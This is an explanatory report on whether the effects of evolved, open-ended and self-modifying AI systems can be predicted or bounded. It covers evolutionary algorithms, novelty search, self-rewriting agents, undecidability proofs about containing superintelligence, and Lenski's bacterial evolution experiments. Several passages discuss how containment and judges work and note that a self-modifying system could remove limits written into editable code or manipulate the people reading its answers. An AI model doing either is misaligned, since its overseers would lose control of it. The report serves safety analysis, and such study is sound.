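# Predictability and boundedness of effects from evolved and open-ended self-improving AI systems

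## What are evolved and open-ended AI systems, and what would it mean to predict or bound their effects?

An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varies candidate solutions, scores them and keeps some as parents of the next generation. The candidates can be strings of bits, neural networks, computer programs or, in recent work, the code of AI agents (programs in which a language model calls tools to carry out a task). An evolved AI system is the product of such an algorithm. This category overlaps with open-ended systems, which keep producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can still learn from, and with self-modifying systems, which change their own code, weights, memory or tools.

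The designer of an evolved or open-ended AI system writes a process, and that process produces what people use. Whether anyone can foresee what the process will produce is a separate question from whether anyone can guarantee that its products stay within a limit, though the two are easily confused.

### One generation of an evolutionary algorithm

Take ten strings of ten bits each, and let a string's score be the number of ones in it. Suppose that the first ten strings, drawn at random, score 7, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 3 and 2, an average of 4.6. The algorithm keeps the best five and deletes the others. It then copies each survivor once and flips each bit of the copy with probability one in ten. The flipping is the variation operator, the part of the algorithm that produces a changed candidate from a parent. One possible outcome:

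| Parent | Score | Bits flipped | Child | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1011011011 | 7 | 2nd | 1111011011 | 8 |
| 0110111010 | 6 | none | 0110111010 | 6 |
| 1100110101 | 6 | 1st | 0100110101 | 5 |
| 0101101100 | 5 | 1st and 4th | 1100101100 | 5 |
| 1001010110 | 5 | 10th | 1001010111 | 6 |

Parents and children together form the next generation. Its average score is 5.9, and its best string has eight ones, up from seven. The improvement comes from discarding the low-scoring strings. Mutation alone would not have produced it, because a string with seven ones loses 0.7 of them on average when mutated and gains 0.3, so its copies average 6.6.

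In this report, fitness means the number of descendants a variant leaves, which is separate from whether the variant is useful to anyone. The strings with four ones had a fitness of zero in this round because the designer had made survival depend on the number of ones.

The simplest version of the algorithm keeps a single string, makes one mutated copy per step, and replaces the string if the copy scores at least as well. *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues, 2014) works out how long this takes to reach a string of all ones. If a string of length n still has s zeros, the chance that a mutation flips exactly one zero and nothing else is at least s/(en), where e is about 2.718. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) uses this bound in a proof. The wait for the next improvement is therefore at most en/s steps on average, and adding up these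 waits from s = n down to s = 1 gives roughly en ln n. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives a sharper formula, en ln n − 1.8925n + (e/2) ln n + 0.5978, which comes to about 47 steps for ten bits.

Individual runs vary widely around that figure. Once one zero is left, each step has only a 3.9% chance of fixing it, so the last bit alone takes 26 steps on average and sometimes far more. Hwang and colleagues derived the mean, spread and shape of the distribution, so the search as a whole can be described very precisely even though nobody can say which bit will flip next. This is possible because the score is easy to climb. Researchers have constructed other scores on which the same algorithm needs on the order of nⁿ steps, far more than the 2ⁿ needed to try every string.

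### Novelty, language models and self-modification

A score meant to measure progress toward a goal can reward steps that lead away from it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a finger trap, which tightens when the victim pulls and opens only after a push inward. Similarly, scoring a maze robot by its closeness to the exit rewards it for entering dead ends that run near the exit. Their alternative, novelty search, does not measure progress. The algorithm records what each candidate did (for the maze robot, where it stopped), computes the average distance to the k most similar behaviours on record, and breeds from the candidates with the largest average. With k = 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 6 metres from the three nearest earlier stopping points gets a novelty score of 3. Sufficiently novel behaviours go into a permanent archive, so repeating one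 earns a low score.

In Lehman and Stanley's experiments on maze navigation and two-legged walking, novelty search clearly outperformed searching for the objective directly. But it also removes the easiest basis for prediction, a target that shows where the search is heading. The remaining basis is the domain, which limits the possible behaviors. Lehman and Stanley point out that the space of possible networks is effectively infinite, but a two-legged robot can move only as physics and its body allow, and many different networks take it to the same spot. Novelty search depends on such limits and, according to *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012), gets lost in unrestricted domains.

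The variation operator can change too. A random edit to a program usually ignores what the program means, whereas a language model can propose a coherent rewrite. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, found that a language model's edits mostly explored fewer program structures than random edits did. They switched off selection, accepted every valid edit for 300 steps, and counted the distinct program structures each chain of edits visited, ignoring differences such as "left" for "right". Chains that replaced program parts at random visited about 143 structures each. The median for the language model was about 10, and 87% of its 150 chains visited fewer than 20.

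So a language model can make the stream of candidates narrower, and in that sense easier to foresee, but it is hard to tell in advance how much narrower. An instruction to include "exploratory modifications" led to 140 structures on average, and one to apply "a small mutation" led to 1.7, but other prompts with nearly the same meaning also gave very different results. Among the seven models that Gurkan and colleagues compared, one produced only a single structure in some chains and another reached 225. These results come from one tiny language for steering an agent around a grid, and they count only structures, even though two programs with the same structure can behave quite differently.

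In all these cases, the rule that makes the changes stays fixed. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes a progression from a fixed loop that evolves artifacts, to agents that modify themselves, to systems in which the process that generates the modifications can also be modified. The changes can be to the underlying model's weights or to its scaffolding (the code, prompts and tools around it), and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) uses this division to sort the field. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) require that the change follow from the agent's own experience and persist. They add that self-evolution with no human intervention is still an aspiration.

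The final stage of that progression exists in experimental form. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code but takes its instructions for improvement from a fixed, handwritten step. They combined the agent that does the task and the agent that does the rewriting into one editable program, so the system can also change how it rewrites itself. On one task, predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, the median test score rose from 0 to 0.71 over 100 rounds, while a version with the rewriter frozen stayed at 0. The rise partly overstates the improvement in prediction, because the first agent scored 0 for giving its answers in the wrong format.

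Even there, the underlying language models were frozen, and the system could not edit the evaluation or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. The fixed parts matter to anyone who wants to set limits, because the system may change or remove a limit written into code it can edit.

### What makes a system open-ended

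Researchers long used "open-ended" loosely, for anything that seemed to go on inventing. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, gave the word a formal definition. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which may be programs, game strategies, designs or anything else. An observer watches, and at time t uses what it has seen so far to predict the artifact that will appear at a later time T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the error of that prediction and E for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for this observer if two conditions hold:

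- Novelty: for every t and every T > t there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Suppose an observer stops learning after seeing ten artifacts, and its prediction error is 0.3 for artifact 20 and 0.6 for artifact 50. Novelty requires that for any artifact, some later one, though not necessarily every later one, is harder for this observer to predict. If the observer instead keeps learning until artifact 40, learnability requires that its error for artifact 50 be lower, say 0.2.

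Two imaginary televisions show why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. The first displays random noise. The observer cannot predict individual frames but soon learns the distribution of the noise. After that, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones, so the output is not novel. The second television switches at intervals to a new, arbitrary kind of noise. It keeps surprising the observer, but watching the earlier channels does not help predict the next one, so the output is not learnable.

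POET, a system that evolves obstacle courses together with the simulated agents that must cross them, meets the definition of open-endedness at least for a while. Mutation keeps producing courses that nobody foresaw, but each mutation is small, so a course's ancestry helps predict its features. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to level off once its agents can solve every terrain that its encoding can describe. They make a similar point about AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion game-like tasks, whose novelty begins to level off after about a month of training. Such systems are open-ended over a finite period. Open-endedness without a time limit is an idealisation, so conclusions drawn from conditions that begin "for every t" may not apply to real systems.

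Whether a system counts as open-ended depends as much on the observer as on the system. An aircraft design may be new and instructive to an engineering student, incomprehensible to a mouse and already familiar to a being that knows far more. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the safety of open-ended agents, adopts the same definition and concludes from its novelty condition that these systems are intrinsically unpredictable. But one can try to predict several different things about a system.

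### Four things one might predict

The narrowest prediction target is the exact string, program or design that the system will produce next. In the ten-bit example, there are 1,024 possible children. The best guess is that the child will be identical to its parent, and that guess is right about 35% of the time.

Prediction can also concern how an existing artifact will behave in a new setting. Zhang and colleagues had agents write reward functions, the scoring rules from which a simulated four-legged robot learns. The agents evolved on the task of making the robot walk forward, then had to write a reward for raising its torso as high as possible. Agents from the hyperagent system almost always got the robot to jump, while agents from a hand-adapted version of the older system often got it only to stand tall. The median test scores, 0.372 and 0.348, were not statistically significantly different,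 so someone who knew only the scores would have had little reason to expect different behaviours.

Average performance over a population or over many runs is often the easiest thing to predict, as the 47 steps show. Similarly, *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) suggests that open-ended search may have higher-level regularities that people could predict and exploit, even if its particular products are too far from the starting conditions to work out beforehand. The paper offers this as a research direction, not a finding.

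Regulators and users mostly care about a system's effects on people. The paper-review agent's score of 0.71 measures agreement with past decisions. If a conference adopted the agent, the effects on authors would depend on which papers it got wrong, how far the editors deferred to it, and whether authors began tailoring their papers to it. The score doesn't measure any of these, so even a perfect forecast of it would not be enough to predict the effects on authors.

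### Three kinds of limit

A limit can make a weaker or a stronger promise. Suppose that in the ten-bit example every flipped bit costs somebody one dollar.

- A hard bound holds in every case that its assumptions cover: one mutation can never cost more than ten dollars, because there are only ten bits.
- A probability bound caps the chance that a specified bad event ever happens: in a million mutations, the chance that even one of them flips all ten bits is at most one in ten thousand.
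- An expected-harm bound caps the average: a mutation costs one dollar on average.

The first depends on the program being unable to touch anything except those ten bits. The other two also depend on the bits flipping at the stated rate. An expected-harm bound still allows rare disasters, since an average loss of one dollar can come from a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million dollars. But it does limit how likely large losses are. If harm is never negative and averages at most one dollar, then by Markov's inequality the chance of losing a hundred dollars or more is at most 1%. A probability bound does not limit how bad the event is if it occurs.

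Sheth and colleagues define safety for open-ended systems in the third way. They assign each future artifact a harm of zero or more, and call it acceptably safe if its expected harm, given what the observer has learned so far, is below a threshold ε. They worry that one artifact can meet this standard while a later one exceeds the threshold. The expected harm is also the observer's own estimate, so an observer with a poor model of the system can assign a low value to a dangerous artifact. The flip rate for the bit strings is known exactly, but for an evolving agent someone has to establish the equivalent rate or find a limit that doesn't depend on it.

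We can sometimes find such a limit even when prediction fails completely. Nobody can predict the next frame of the noisy television, but no pixel will ever be brighter than the screen allows. Growth can also be predictable without having a built-in limit. If a program and all its copies each copy themselves once an hour, we can calculate in advance that there will be 2³⁰ copies, a little over a billion, after 30 hours. The program's rule sets no maximum, so the copying continues until the disk is full.

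## Are such systems unpredictable in principle?

Researchers have given three main arguments that such systems are unpredictable in principle. These are based on the definition of open-endedness, the gap in intelligence between a system and the people watching it, and theorems about what computers can decide. All three show real limits on forecasting, but it is much less clear that they show limits on keeping people safe.

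### Novelty as unpredictability

*Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the *Position* paper, argues that if continuing novelty is part of what makes a system open-ended, it may be impossible to assess its future artifacts for safety in advance. Its example is a system that produces ever more novel scientific discoveries, a few of which are unsafe, such as the recipe for a dangerous new virus. The people who start the system will struggle to predict what it will discover much later, and therefore whether those discoveries will be safe.

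The formal version starts from the novelty condition, which is about an observer's average errors. Sheth and colleagues then assume that a larger error means the observer gave the artifact a lower probability. This is true of a common measure of error, −ln p, where p is the probability the observer gave to what appeared. A probability of 0.1 gives an error of 2.3, and 0.001 gives 6.9. They conclude that a less predictable artifact is always still to come, which makes it hard to anticipate whether the whole series will be safe.

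The inference from a larger error to a lower probability can fail when both are averaged. An observer who always gives the right artifact a probability of 0.5 has an average error of 0.69. A second observer gives it 0.9 nine times out of ten and 0.0001 the tenth time. This observer has a larger average error, 1.02, but also a larger average probability, 0.81.

The definition of open-endedness requires prediction errors to keep rising, but they can do so without ever becoming large. Suppose an observer who has seen t artifacts predicts artifact T with an error of 1 + 1/t − 1/T. The error grows with T and shrinks with t, so the system meets both conditions for open-endedness. But the error never exceeds 2, so the observer always gives the right artifact a probability of more than 13%.

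The learnability condition also means that an observer who keeps watching the system will predict any given future artifact better than one who stopped early. This is a reason to assess an open-ended system repeatedly, as Sheth and colleagues recommend, and not only before switching it on. They warn that the system's goals may change as it runs, so old test results can go out of date.

It may still be possible to predict whether a system will cause harm when its artifacts are completely unpredictable. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, as open-ended. During training it produced a series of strategies with moves that professionals would have thought improbable. Players who studied those strategies won more often against it, but further training produced strategies that beat those players too. Nobody could foresee these strategies,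 but because they consisted only of placing stones on a board, it was clear in advance that they would not injure people.

The definition allows this because the observer chooses how to measure error. According to Hughes and colleagues, that choice determines which features of an artifact count as interesting. An observer who cares only whether AlphaGo's strategies will injure someone can predict "no" every time and never be wrong, so AlphaGo is not open-ended for that observer. To show that a novel system's harms are unpredictable, one therefore has to show that the system stays novel when the observer measures error in predicting harm.

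That is plausible for the virus example. Some biological recipes are dangerous, and a search for novelty keeps moving away from the recipes people have already studied. If one in a thousand known compounds is toxic, we can infer little from that rate about compounds unlike any of them. Even a chemist who knows exactly which compound a system will propose next may have no idea whether it is toxic.

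Sheth and colleagues contrast open-ended AI with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to get a high score from a fixed reward function. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so an observer can use the reward function to make some predictions. Novelty search provides no such basis for prediction. But AlphaGo counts as open-ended even though it had a fixed reward for winning, and the hyperagents also evolved under a fixed evaluation. A missing objective and continuing novelty are therefore separate sources of unpredictability, and the definition of open-endedness requires only the novelty.

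### A less intelligent observer

The argument from intelligence doesn't depend on novelty, and it applies even if we know what the system is trying to achieve. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a short proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
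3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence, so no person can make such predictions.

Yampolskiy's proof rules out only perfect prediction, so an observer who predicts 999 out of 1,000 decisions correctly is not a counterexample. He accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance. He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, estimating surprise as proportional to the gap in intelligence between the observer and the system, but the proof does not support this.

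The second step is also open to doubt. A person could predict a program's decision by running a copy of it on the same input, which requires a computer but not great intelligence. Yampolskiy could reply that the person and the copy together are as smart as the superintelligence. But the proof would then apply only to people who cannot run a copy, and developers who test a system before releasing it can.

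A different reply is that we often care about the result and not the steps. A beginner who watches a chess master play another beginner can't foresee the moves but can be confident about who will win. Yampolskiy himself gives the example of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose developers did not know which move it would make at each turn. They could predict only that it would try to win, and that prediction was correct.

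In such cases greater intelligence makes the moves harder to predict but the result easier to predict. Arbital, an online reference work that Yampolskiy quotes, calls this combination "Vingean uncertainty", after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. According to Arbital, an agent that designs a smarter agent or rewrites its own code must therefore approve the new design without knowing exactly what that design will do. If it had to foresee every action first, it could never approve a successor more intelligent than itself.

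The chess reply depends on knowing the goal, which designers of real systems may know only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better". For an evolved system, even knowing the exact selection criterion may not be enough. Sheth and colleagues point out that evolution selected humans for inclusive fitness (roughly, success in passing on genes, including through relatives), but humans do not value it for its own sake. Someone who predicted human behaviour from that criterion alone would fail to predict that people want sugary food and use protection during sex.

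Prediction is also harder in a new setting. Deep Blue's record is evidence about chess and little else. In a domain that people only partly understand, such as human psychology, a system may succeed by means that nobody had thought of. According to Arbital, even a system less competent than people overall could do this by searching a part of the domain that humans find hard to handle. This possibility matters more for today's evolutionary algorithms than the proof does, because the proof covers only superintelligence.

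Finally, we can know that a system will succeed without knowing how. In chess this doesn't matter, because no route to checkmate hurts anyone. But a system that reliably cuts a hospital's costs might do it by negotiating cheaper supplies or by turning patients away. Yampolskiy claims that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world and that most of them are unsafe. He does not show that most are unsafe, but even a few unsafe paths would make a forecast of success a poor guide to harm.

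We can know some limits on what an agent can do whether or not we can predict what it will do. According to Arbital, for example, we understand chemistry well enough to believe that no agent, however smart, can turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents.

Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability makes a completely safe AI impossible doesn't follow from his proof. A system with no harmful actions available is safe even if we can't predict which action it will choose. His conclusion also requires the premise that the system has harmful actions available. Many useful systems do, but this depends on their access to the world rather than their intelligence.

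### What no program can decide

If people are not smart enough to predict a system, they might write a program to do it for them. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Any program meant to solve it must sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer.

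Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to almost anything we might want to know about what programs do. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, such as ever printing the letter X, then no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property. The theorem doesn't apply to features of a program's text, such as its length, which are easy to check.

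Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this reasoning to harm. Suppose there were a program called Harm that took any program and its input, always finished, and correctly reported whether running the program would harm people. Now take any program T that has no access to the outside world, and any input I for it. Write a new program with two instructions:

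1. Run T on I.
2. Then do something harmful.

The new program reaches its second instruction only if T stops. It is therefore harmful if T stops and harmless if T runs forever. We could then find out whether T stops, for any T and any I, by giving this program to Harm. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

Suppose T searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that there is no such number. To judge correctly whether the two-instruction program is harmful, such a test would have to settle the conjecture.

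To apply this theorem to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program on any input and has at least one harmful action available. They define containment as a control strategy that blocks the machine when it would harm people and lets it run otherwise. Such a strategy would have to compute Harm, so they conclude that containment cannot be computed.

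*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects that engineers deal with particular programs, not arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this. The problem returns for a single machine that can run every program, because its input can contain any T. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems we want it to solve are not arbitrary. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that such a restricted machine could help with epidemics, poverty or climate change, because they think it would need a general-purpose language and the state of the world as input.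 They may be right, but the theorem does not address how useful a restricted system would be.

Undecidability about harm can also be avoided without restricting what the machine can compute, by leaving it no harmful action to take. The proof relies on T being harmless as long as it has no access to the outside world. By the same reasoning, a machine that can run every program but has no harmful action available is harmless whatever it runs, so a one-line program that always answers "no harm" is correct. Undecidability about harm arises only when a machine has both unlimited computation and a harmful action available. But a machine with no effect on the world is useless, and Alfonseca and colleagues note that even a narrow channel for answers carries some risk, because the machine might manipulate the people who read them.

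Their definition of containment also excludes any control strategy that blocks safe programs, so blocking every program doesn't count, even though it prevents all harm. Sound verifiers fall between that extreme and a perfect test. They accept only safe programs but may reject some of them. For example, suppose that every harmful action requires a command from a known list, and that programs cannot create or fetch new commands while running. A verifier could then reject any program whose text contains a listed command. It would never accept a harmful program, but it would reject all the two-instruction programs above, including the safe ones in which T never stops.

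Alfonseca and colleagues say that the best achievable result in practice is an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. With a sound verifier, all the errors can be rejections of safe programs. An evolutionary algorithm can tolerate many such rejections because it already discards much of what it produces. But a verifier that rejected nearly every useful candidate would stop the search.

### Systems built to stop

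If undecidability comes from programs that may run forever, one remedy is to use only programs that are guaranteed to halt. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems from parts that provably have the desired property, joined in ways that provably preserve it. A finite set of such parts can form infinitely many systems that provably have the property. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because nobody has to decide whether an arbitrary existing program has it.

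An ordinary neural network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of operations, so it always stops. Suppose we also have a program that determines whether a given output is acceptable for a given input. If inputs are L bits long, we can check whether every output is acceptable by running the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and applying the program to each result. With 20 bits, that takes about a million runs. With 100 bits, it would take about 40 trillion years at a billion runs a second, so the question is decidable but far out of practical reach.

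Melo and colleagues suggest a less demanding method: applying the judge to each output as it appears and replacing any unacceptable output with a harmless default. Every output the system releases then passes the judge, whatever the network computed. The guarantee is only as good as the judge, and they say that defining one is the main practical difficulty.

Agents make the problem harder still. Software can cut off a language model's answer after a fixed number of steps, but an agent may call the model repeatedly until the model's output marks the task as finished, which may never happen. A judge that approves each answer separately may also miss the combined effect of many answers. Melo and colleagues propose a counter, or something equivalent, that forces the whole agent into a final state after a set number of steps. In a self-modifying agent, the counter would have to be somewhere the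 agent cannot edit.

Melo and colleagues stress that a system that always stops is not necessarily aligned with human values. They claim that guaranteed stopping makes alignment decidable, but this holds only if the size of the input is also limited. For example, a program could take a whole number n, run another program T for n steps, and do something harmful only if T has stopped by then. This program always stops, but some n leads to harm only if T eventually stops, so deciding whether the program is ever harmful would require solving the halting problem.

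Real computers have finite memory, so in principle we can determine whether a program running on one will ever stop. A machine with M bits of memory has at most 2ᴹ memory states, and we could follow it until it stops or repeats a state. But one megabit allows about 2^1,000,000 states, which is too many to follow in practice. Melo and colleagues add that checking one computer this way would take a much larger computer, which would itself need checking.

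### The price of decidability

Making a system decidable may limit how far it can evolve. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016) prove in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* that strongly open-ended evolution requires undecidability in deterministic systems with infinitely many possible states. They call evolution strongly open-ended if complexity keeps reaching new highs without large drops, under measures that treat random strings as simple.

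The proof relies on the fact that a method for predicting something also describes it. Suppose an algorithm can recognise when a system has adapted to its environment. We could run the system from the start, apply the algorithm at every step, and stop at the first success. This procedure describes the waiting time, which therefore cannot be much more complex than the system, its environment, its starting state and the algorithm combined. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues extend the idea to later adaptations, showing that if an algorithm can compute when these occur, infinitely many of them have low complexity. This contradicts the requirement that complexity never drop far.

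The theorem is about when and how a system adapts, not about harm. It covers only systems with infinitely many states, so it doesn't apply to POET and AdA, whose novelty eventually runs out. Decidability need not limit what such systems can actually achieve.

Some questions about what a program will do have a computable answer, but the only way to find it is to run the program. Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. It is a milder obstacle than undecidability, because anyone can learn the state after a million steps by running a million steps. But the run can be long even for a tiny program. Alfonseca and colleagues cite a Turing machine, a very simple model of a computer, with only five internal states that runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. For a system that acts in the world, a test run predicts its behaviour only if the test environment responds as the world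 would.

Some irreducible physical processes are still predictable at a coarser level of description, according to work by Israeli and Goldenfeld that Yampolskiy cites. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* makes a broader claim, based on Turing's result and Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable and irreducible ways. Even if this is true, it does not follow that every question about such an AI is undecidable, and the question that matters for safety may be decidable.

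### Unpredictable systems with known limits

All three arguments apply to a hypothetical Go program that never runs out of new strategies, plays better than any human, and can write and run any search program. Nobody can list its future strategies in advance, no human can foresee all its moves, and no algorithm can decide, for every search program it might write, whether that program will finish. But the Go program can do no more than place a stone each turn if its only connection to the world is a separate program that it cannot alter, which accepts one legal move per turn and passes on nothing else.

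If the same system is given control of a bank account with $1,000 in it and no overdraft, it is no harder to predict than before, but it can now lose someone up to $1,000.

Together, the arguments rule out a complete forecast of what such a system will do and a general test that sorts all programs into harmful and harmless without error. They do not show that the system's harm is unlimited, because that depends on which actions it can take. They also do not show how often a real evolved system will surprise the people who run it, which has to be determined by experiment.

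## How repeatable is evolution when it is run again?

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to some point in the past and letting it run again. *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories* quotes his conclusion that any replay would follow "a pathway radically different from the road actually taken". *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* takes the opposite view, because separate lineages often evolve similar solutions. For example, bacteria and archaea evolved rotating flagella independently.

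Researchers can rerun evolution in a flask or on a computer, though they can't rerun the history of life. If the reruns have similar results, researchers can use past runs to forecast future ones, even when nobody can work out the result from first principles.

Much of the debate concerns whether evolution is "contingent". *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* points out that this can mean either that an event is unlikely, or that it depends on some earlier event and becomes quite likely once that has happened. Someone who knows which earlier event to look for may be able to forecast a result that is contingent only in the second sense.

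### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve identical populations of *E. coli*. Every day, researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample, which they can later thaw to compete against its descendants or to restart evolution from that point.

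To measure fitness, the researchers mix two kinds of bacteria and compare their growth rates. A population with a fitness of 1.5 grows 1.5 times as fast as the ancestor it is competing with. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, fitted two curves to the average fitness w after t generations, using data from 50,000 generations:

- Hyperbolic: w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431)
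- Power law: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

Both curves flatten over time, but the hyperbolic curve never exceeds 1.70, while the power law has no upper limit. When Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski fitted the curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted the later measurements accurately and the hyperbolic curve predicted too little improvement.

*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) then tested the curves fitted to the first 50,000 generations on another 10,000 generations, using more than 1,100 competitions involving nine of the populations.

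| Generations | Observed gain | Power law | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 2.7% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 40,000 to 60,000 | 5.1% | 3.9% | 1.3% |

The power law's predictions were much closer, though still too low. If the power law were exactly right, a gap as large as the one seen over the full 20,000 generations would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time.

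The individual populations also stayed fairly close in fitness, with a standard deviation of about 5%. Part of that spread came from three populations whose mutation rates had risen roughly a hundredfold. These were fitter than the other six at all three time points. The standard deviation among the five most ordinary populations was only 1 to 2%. The experiment's website, The LTEE, suggests that the similarity may not be surprising, because fitness adds together the effects of all the underlying changes. Different sets of mutations can produce much the same growth rate.

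For the same reason, we can learn little from the curve about what is evolving. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that a slowing fitness curve alone is barely enough to distinguish between competing models of how mutations combine. The power law may not be specific to bacteria. Wiser (2015) found it in Avida, a program in which self-copying digital organisms mutate and compete, in both the simplest and the most complex environments he tried.

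The forecast also doesn't cover the populations for which it would have been most interesting. Lenski and colleagues left out three of the twelve because the standard competitions no longer worked on them. One of the three had evolved the ability to eat something the other populations couldn't.

### An ability that evolved once

The bacteria grow in a medium that contains a little glucose, intended as their food, and also citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations no population used the citrate, although each had undergone billions of mutations. By generation 31,500, one population had evolved the ability to use it.

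Someone who had stopped the experiment at generation 30,000 would have seen citrate use in none of the twelve populations. That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because if each population had a 22% chance of evolving the ability by then, all twelve would still have failed about 5% of the time. It also doesn't show what would happen in later generations.

Citrate use might have required one extremely rare mutation, or ordinary mutations that help only after others have occurred. A single rare mutation should be equally likely at any point in the population's history, according to National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*. To distinguish between the two possibilities, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, used the frozen samples to restart evolution from many points in that history,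 in three separate sets of replays.

Blount and colleagues found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells grown from the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 clones from the first 15,000 generations. Later clones evolved the ability to use citrate significantly more often. The researchers concluded that some enabling mutation had arisen by generation 20,000, more than 10,000 generations before anyone could see its effect.

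In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) dispute that history played this role. They obtained citrate users from a different strain of *E. coli*, K12, within 12 to 100 generations by making citrate the only food. When they kept the glucose but moved the bacteria to fresh medium weekly instead of daily, citrate users appeared after one or two transfers. They point out that Lenski's strain has a defective gene that stops it recovering a by-product of citrate use, so it needs an extra mutation. They put the probability of getting both necessary changes at about 10⁻¹⁴ and estimate that about 10¹⁴ cells had lived by the time citrate use evolved, so we should expect roughly one success.

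This calculation may explain the long wait, but not why later clones did better in the replays. They might have done better because they already carried part of the necessary combination, in which case their success did depend on their history. Minnich and Hovde do show how much the odds depend on the set-up. They think that if Lenski had started with K12, all twelve populations would probably have evolved citrate use quickly. One in twelve is therefore the frequency for one strain on one feeding schedule, and it could be a very poor forecast for a different strain or schedule.

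Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) report in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that descendants of the first citrate users came to dominate their population and then diversified. The other eleven populations still could not use citrate after 30 years.

### Why the order of mutations matters

Suppose mutation A is harmful alone but helpful in an organism that already has mutation B, which is always helpful. Selection can then build the combination only if B comes first. Biologists call this kind of interaction epistasis. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that without epistasis, history would not matter in this way, because later changes would not depend on earlier ones.

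Epistasis can also make evolution more predictable by blocking most of the possible routes. In *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006) studied five mutations in an enzyme that protects bacteria from an antibiotic. Together, the mutations increase resistance about 100,000-fold. They can occur in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, but selection can follow an order only if every step increases resistance.

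Five mutations in a bacterial gene together greatly increase resistance to an antibiotic, and they can occur in 120 different orders. Weinreich and colleagues found that only 18 of these orders increase resistance at every step. Many of those 18 are very unlikely, because at some point a different mutation would probably spread first. The team suggested that protein evolution may therefore be largely reproducible.

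Weinreich and colleagues chose the five mutations because they already knew that the combination worked. Their count therefore predicts the route to that combination, but not whether a population might evolve resistance through a different set of mutations. It also assumes that mutations arise one at a time and that each must be beneficial immediately.

### Separating adaptation, chance and history

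When two populations end up different, the cause could be luck during the experiment or a difference from the start. Travisano, Mongold and colleagues (1995) separated these causes in *Experimental Tests of the Roles of Adaptation, Chance, and History in Evolution*. They took bacteria with different histories, founded several identical populations from each, and let them all evolve in the same new environment.

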